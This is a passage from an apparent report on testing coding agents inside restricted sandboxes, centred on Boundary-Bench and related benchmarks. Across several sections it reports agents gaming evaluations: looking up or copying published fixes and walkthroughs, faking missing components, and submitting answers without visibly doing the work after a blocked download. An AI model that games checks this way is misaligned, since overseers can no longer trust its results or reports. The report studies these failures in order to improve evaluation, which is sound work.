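Other limits remain, including the maximum length of a single output. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded that maximum in its leaderboard run, and the team had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs. The model used 21.6 billion tokens in the run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

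Version 4.0 also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

The team now uses version numbers to tell users what to do with old results. A change to the first number means evaluators must rerun the agents, a change to the second means they only need to regrade the old runs, and a change to the third means the old scores remain valid. By the same logic, a new sandbox policy requires new runs, while a corrected verifier requires only regrading.

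### Verifiers that reject valid work

Some of Boundary-Bench's original verifiers rejected work that restricted agents had completed. One example is the `sqlite-with-gcov` task, in which the agent must build SQLite in the workspace and make it available on the PATH, the list of directories the shell searches for programs.

An agent with administrator rights can install SQLite in a system directory that every user's PATH includes. Under Boundary-Bench's strictest policy, those directories are read-only, so agents added the workspace to their own PATH instead. The verifier used the administrator's PATH, did not find SQLite, and failed all 36 runs.

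The corrected verifier, which also checks the build directory, accepted 80.6% of the runs, compared with 97.2% under the open baseline. The policy therefore lowered the acceptance rate on this task by about 17 points, not the 97 it had appeared to.

Davidovich and colleagues allowed such repairs to add a place for the verifier to look, but not to remove or weaken any other check. They also required the same repaired verifier to run under every policy. Without this requirement, restricted agents might have faced an easier test than unrestricted ones.

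Of the five verifier repairs, only one other changed any results, raising `adaptive-rejection-sampler` from no successes to seven. Together, the two repairs add 36 passes across the 3,204 runs under the strictest policy, or 1.1 percentage points. The main results use the original verifiers, so they overstate the average loss by roughly that much.

Memory limits and missing software can affect the verifier as well as the agent. Dan and colleagues found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests for projects written in Go ran across a whole repository, which sometimes exhausted memory or time. They limited the tests to the relevant packages in 253 tasks. In another task, a test could not run because the container lacked a security library, and the verifier counted the skipped test as a failure.

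Many verifiers are faulty even without a sandbox. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned a benchmark it had helped create. Its staff audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and OpenAI says at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro were broken. A task that rejects correct work under every policy can't be used to measure how much a sandbox reduces an agent's usefulness.

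### Passing without doing the work

The opposite error occurred in `count-dataset-tokens`, which requires the agent to download a dataset from Hugging Face and count its tokens. The strictest policy makes this task impossible. In one run, the proxy refused the download, and the transcript doesn't show the agent retrieving anything another way or counting tokens, yet it submitted the correct number. The run passed because the verifier checked only whether the answer file contained that number.

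Davidovich and colleagues found 13 passes of this kind. The models may have remembered the number from training, but the transcripts cannot prove it. Even if all 13 happened under the strictest policy, they would raise its average score by only 0.4 points. The blocked download also made the fault easier to find, because with an open network a remembered answer could easily be mistaken for a calculated one.

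Network restrictions can't prevent models from reproducing benchmark solutions they have memorized. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, models reproduced details of solutions word for word when given only a task's identifier. Evaluators need new tasks, or verifiers that require evidence that the model did the work.

Closing the network can cause false passes. In tests by Dan and colleagues, a few agents could not download a software component, so they made a fake version of it. These runs passed when the verifier ran in the agent's own container. They failed when the researchers applied only the agent's code changes to a fresh container and tested them there, because the fakes were not part of those changes. This method can still miss a fake inside the submitted code, so the researchers also inspect the code.

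### Refusals by the model's provider

A model's provider can stop a run from outside the sandbox. OpenAI and Anthropic screen requests for possible misuse, and security-related tasks sometimes set off their filters. In Boundary-Bench, the filters affected 98 runs, which came from 16 of the 89 tasks. They ended 73 of those runs, 70 of which counted as failures.

The harness affected how much a refusal disrupted a run. When OpenAI's filter interrupted GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex reconnected and tried again. Of the 43 affected runs, 25 continued to the end and 23 passed. In the other 55 runs, which used Anthropic's models, every refusal ended the run without a retry.

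Results can also depend on who runs the test. Davidovich and colleagues had not enrolled in OpenAI's programme for approved security work, which gives members more permissive filtering. An enrolled company might get a higher score with the same model and sandbox.

Some agents refused or triggered filters far more often in a test made up entirely of security tasks. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 attempts at security puzzles by agents based on nine models. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's filter in 30%.

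Terminal-Bench removed two tasks because of refusals, which made its scores a cleaner measure of skill. But a company that does similar work would want to know about the refusals, because its developers will run into them too.

### Whether to open the network

Agents may look up the answers if the network is open, but if it is closed, they may fail because they can't get a package or web page that any developer could use.

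CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described this problem in December 2025. It had left the network open on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install packages, and OpenAI's o3 used that access to read newer versions of the projects it was fixing. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, models found answers in published walkthroughs. CAISI estimates that such lookups produced at least 0.3% of the Cybench results. The behaviour was far more common in tests in 2026.

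| Test | What agents did with an open network |
|---|---|
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | o3 solved two of 498 tasks after reading newer code |
| *DoGBench*, an earlier version | 31% of runs retrieved the original code change |
| Dan and colleagues, original SWE-Bench Pro | One model copied the published fix in 351 solved tasks |
| Dan and colleagues, revised SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs |

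The figures cannot establish a trend because the benchmarks and detection methods differ. In a further 6% of runs in the earlier version of *DoGBench*, the agent copied from other agents' work. A closed network alone would not have stopped this, because the agents shared a machine.

A model that copies an answer may still have been able to find it on its own. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of the 351 tasks for which it had copied solutions, and failed the other 114. Open network access had therefore inflated the score on the 731 tasks by as much as 16 points. But discarding every copied solution would have wrongly removed about two-thirds of them.

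Closing the network also keeps agents from opening the further details and images that some bug reports link to. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this loss and bans web retrieval because it treats leaked answers as the greater risk. It also bans two Git commands for viewing a project's history. If a harness cannot disable them, a successful run counts as a failure if the agent used either one. Developers often consult a project's history to understand its code, so this rule may fail agents that found the solution themselves.

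In *BeyondSWE*, agents without web tools scored 1.6 points lower on average, but they could still download packages through the shell. Closing the network completely could therefore lower scores by more.

A test can also open the network for only part of a run. Dan and colleagues keep it open while they prepare the container, allow only the model's own connection while the agent works, and open it again for the verifier.

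An agent that can reach only package registries can still find the fix for a bug it is being tested on. o3 sometimes did this by installing the latest version of a library and reading the fix there. An evaluator could prevent this with a local package store that holds only versions older than the fix. Boundary-Bench's strictest policy allows both PyPI and GitHub, so its network limit would not reliably stop agents from looking up answers to bugs in public projects.

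### A restriction that defines the task

Evaluators sometimes remove a tool because the test would measure something else if the agent had it. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of small models that can run on a single graphics card. The agent received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to produce an input that crashed the faulty version but not the corrected one.

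The container had no internet access, no compiler and no Python. Agents submitted their attempts to a server, which ran them and returned the results. The researchers wanted to use the number of submissions to study how agents search for an answer. With a compiler, an agent could have built the program and tried inputs privately, which would have made the number of submissions a much less useful measure of its search.

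The files for one of the ten tasks accidentally included a prebuilt copy of the program, which broke this design. Agents executed that copy in 27 of 36 runs, so the submission counts for that task are not comparable with those for the other tasks.

The researchers kept the restriction that defined what they were measuring, but raised the benchmark's usual time limit from one hour to two. The one-hour limit cut off the slowest models more often than the rest, which would have biased a comparison of model sizes.

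Leaving out Python may still have had the side effect of making the hardest step, creating a working input file, harder. In nearly every run the researchers examined, the agent found the faulty function and correctly explained the flaw. The main difference in failed runs was that the agent could not turn this explanation into a working input file. A developer would often use a short Python script to create one. The best configurations solved 21 of their 30 runs, and they might have solved more with ordinary tools.

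### Guidance for safety evaluations

False failures matter most in safety evaluations, because they can make a dangerous model look harmless. Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, separate "spurious" failures from real ones. Spurious failures have a simple fix and reveal little about the model's underlying capability. METR's examples include wrong time limits, faulty scoring and a sandbox that is stricter than intended. METR also counts ethical refusals as spurious, because a little extra training could probably remove them.

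When the test setup causes a run to fail, METR recommends fixing the cause and running the task again, continuing from the point of failure, or counting the run as a success. A low score may make a model look safer, but a developer can't use reruns to lower the score. In a product comparison, the temptation is to use reruns to raise it, so evaluators should decide in advance which runs they will repeat. Davidovich and colleagues reran only attempts in which the equipment had malfunctioned.

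METR calls its recommendations informed guesses, and they concern capability rather than usefulness. For the problems in this section, the two purposes call for different treatment:

| What happened | Measuring capability | Measuring usefulness under a policy |
|---|---|---|
| A memory spike ended the run | Add memory and rerun | Count a failure if users will have the same limit |
| The policy blocked a necessary download | Allow it and rerun | Count a failure |
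| The provider refused a request | Find a route without the refusal, or report it separately | Count a failure |
| The verifier rejected valid work | Correct the verifier and regrade | Correct the verifier and regrade |
| The agent copied the answer | Discard the pass and test again without access to the answer | Discard the pass and test again without access to the answer |

METR also treats giving up early as a spurious failure. In a sandbox, however, a user may prefer an agent that stops at a blocked step and reports it. Making the agent more persistent could therefore improve a capability estimate but make the agent worse to work with.

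Token budgets can hide capability too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the institute's security tasks became solvable only with ten million tokens or more. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI therefore recommends reporting performance at several budgets.

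The same method could show what kind of harm a sandbox does. Suppose a task takes 8 million tokens with open access, and working around the sandbox's restrictions raises that by 70%, to 13.6 million. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the agent succeeds without the sandbox and fails inside it. With 20 million, it succeeds in both, and the sandbox only increases the number of tokens used. If the sandbox's policy makes the task impossible, the agent fails inside it at any budget.

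Evaluators can find many of these problems by reading transcripts, but people can't read thousands of long runs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* continues the centre's work on using AI to analyze them. CAISI had people check the cases of cheating its tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

### Should benchmarks share a restricted policy?

Davidovich and colleagues propose that benchmarks should routinely report results in a common restricted environment. Buyers could then compare agents under conditions closer to their own, and a benchmark that has become too easy might separate the best models again.

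Preparing the tasks would take a lot of work because every new benchmark would need the same solvability checks and verifier repairs as Terminal-Bench. This is partly why Davidovich and colleagues used only one benchmark. The 23 engineers who reviewed flagged tasks for Dan and colleagues spent a total of 404 hours on 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. This gives a sense of how long careful review takes, though the engineers were not checking a security policy.

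Model fees are a smaller obstacle on short tasks. Three attempts at all 89 tasks under the strictest policy cost about $1,118 in total for the five bundles whose costs appear in the first Boundary-Bench table. Newer benchmarks can cost far more. Sonnet 5's Terminal-Bench 4.0 run used 21.6 billion tokens, which would cost $4,320 even at $0.20 per million, the lowest Sonnet 5 rate in the price list used by Che and colleagues.

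Measuring small effects also requires repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. One run per policy could not reliably detect the further loss of roughly two points that Boundary-Bench's strictest policy caused once administrator rights were removed.

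The more serious objection is that companies' policies differ. A company that blocks the whole network would learn little from a test that allows 205 domains. Harness developers could also tune their products to the shared policy, for example by telling the agent which allowed sites carry substitutes for blocked ones. Scores would then rise without any improvement under other policies. Davidovich and colleagues themselves argue that a company should choose a model under its own policy, which a shared policy can't replace.

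A score under a common policy would still be useful beside the open baseline, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast for every company. Benchmark maintainers could make it more useful by publishing the domains, privileges and writable directories that each task's worked solution needs. A company could then identify the tasks its own policy affects and test agents on those first. In Boundary-Bench, those would have been 39 of the 89 tasks, since success on the other 50 barely changed.

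Leaderboards also need to show more than one harness per model, because the harness that scores best with open access may not score best in a sandbox. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists only the best-scoring harness for each model on its Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

### What a report should disclose

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives a good example of disclosure. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware and resources behind its results. The team also reproduced OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4 to check that its own equipment worked. A report on agents in a sandbox should include at least the following:

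- the model, its effort setting, the harness version and the benchmark version
- the allowed domains, writable directories and privileges, and what the agent knew about them
- the guaranteed and maximum memory, the processor, time and token limits, and whether the score was still rising at the highest budget
- the tasks that the policy makes impossible, with scores both including and excluding them
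- any changes to the verifier, and whether it ran in a fresh container
- the number of attempts, infrastructure errors and provider refusals, and the rule for repeating runs
- the checks for copied or remembered answers, and how many passes they removed
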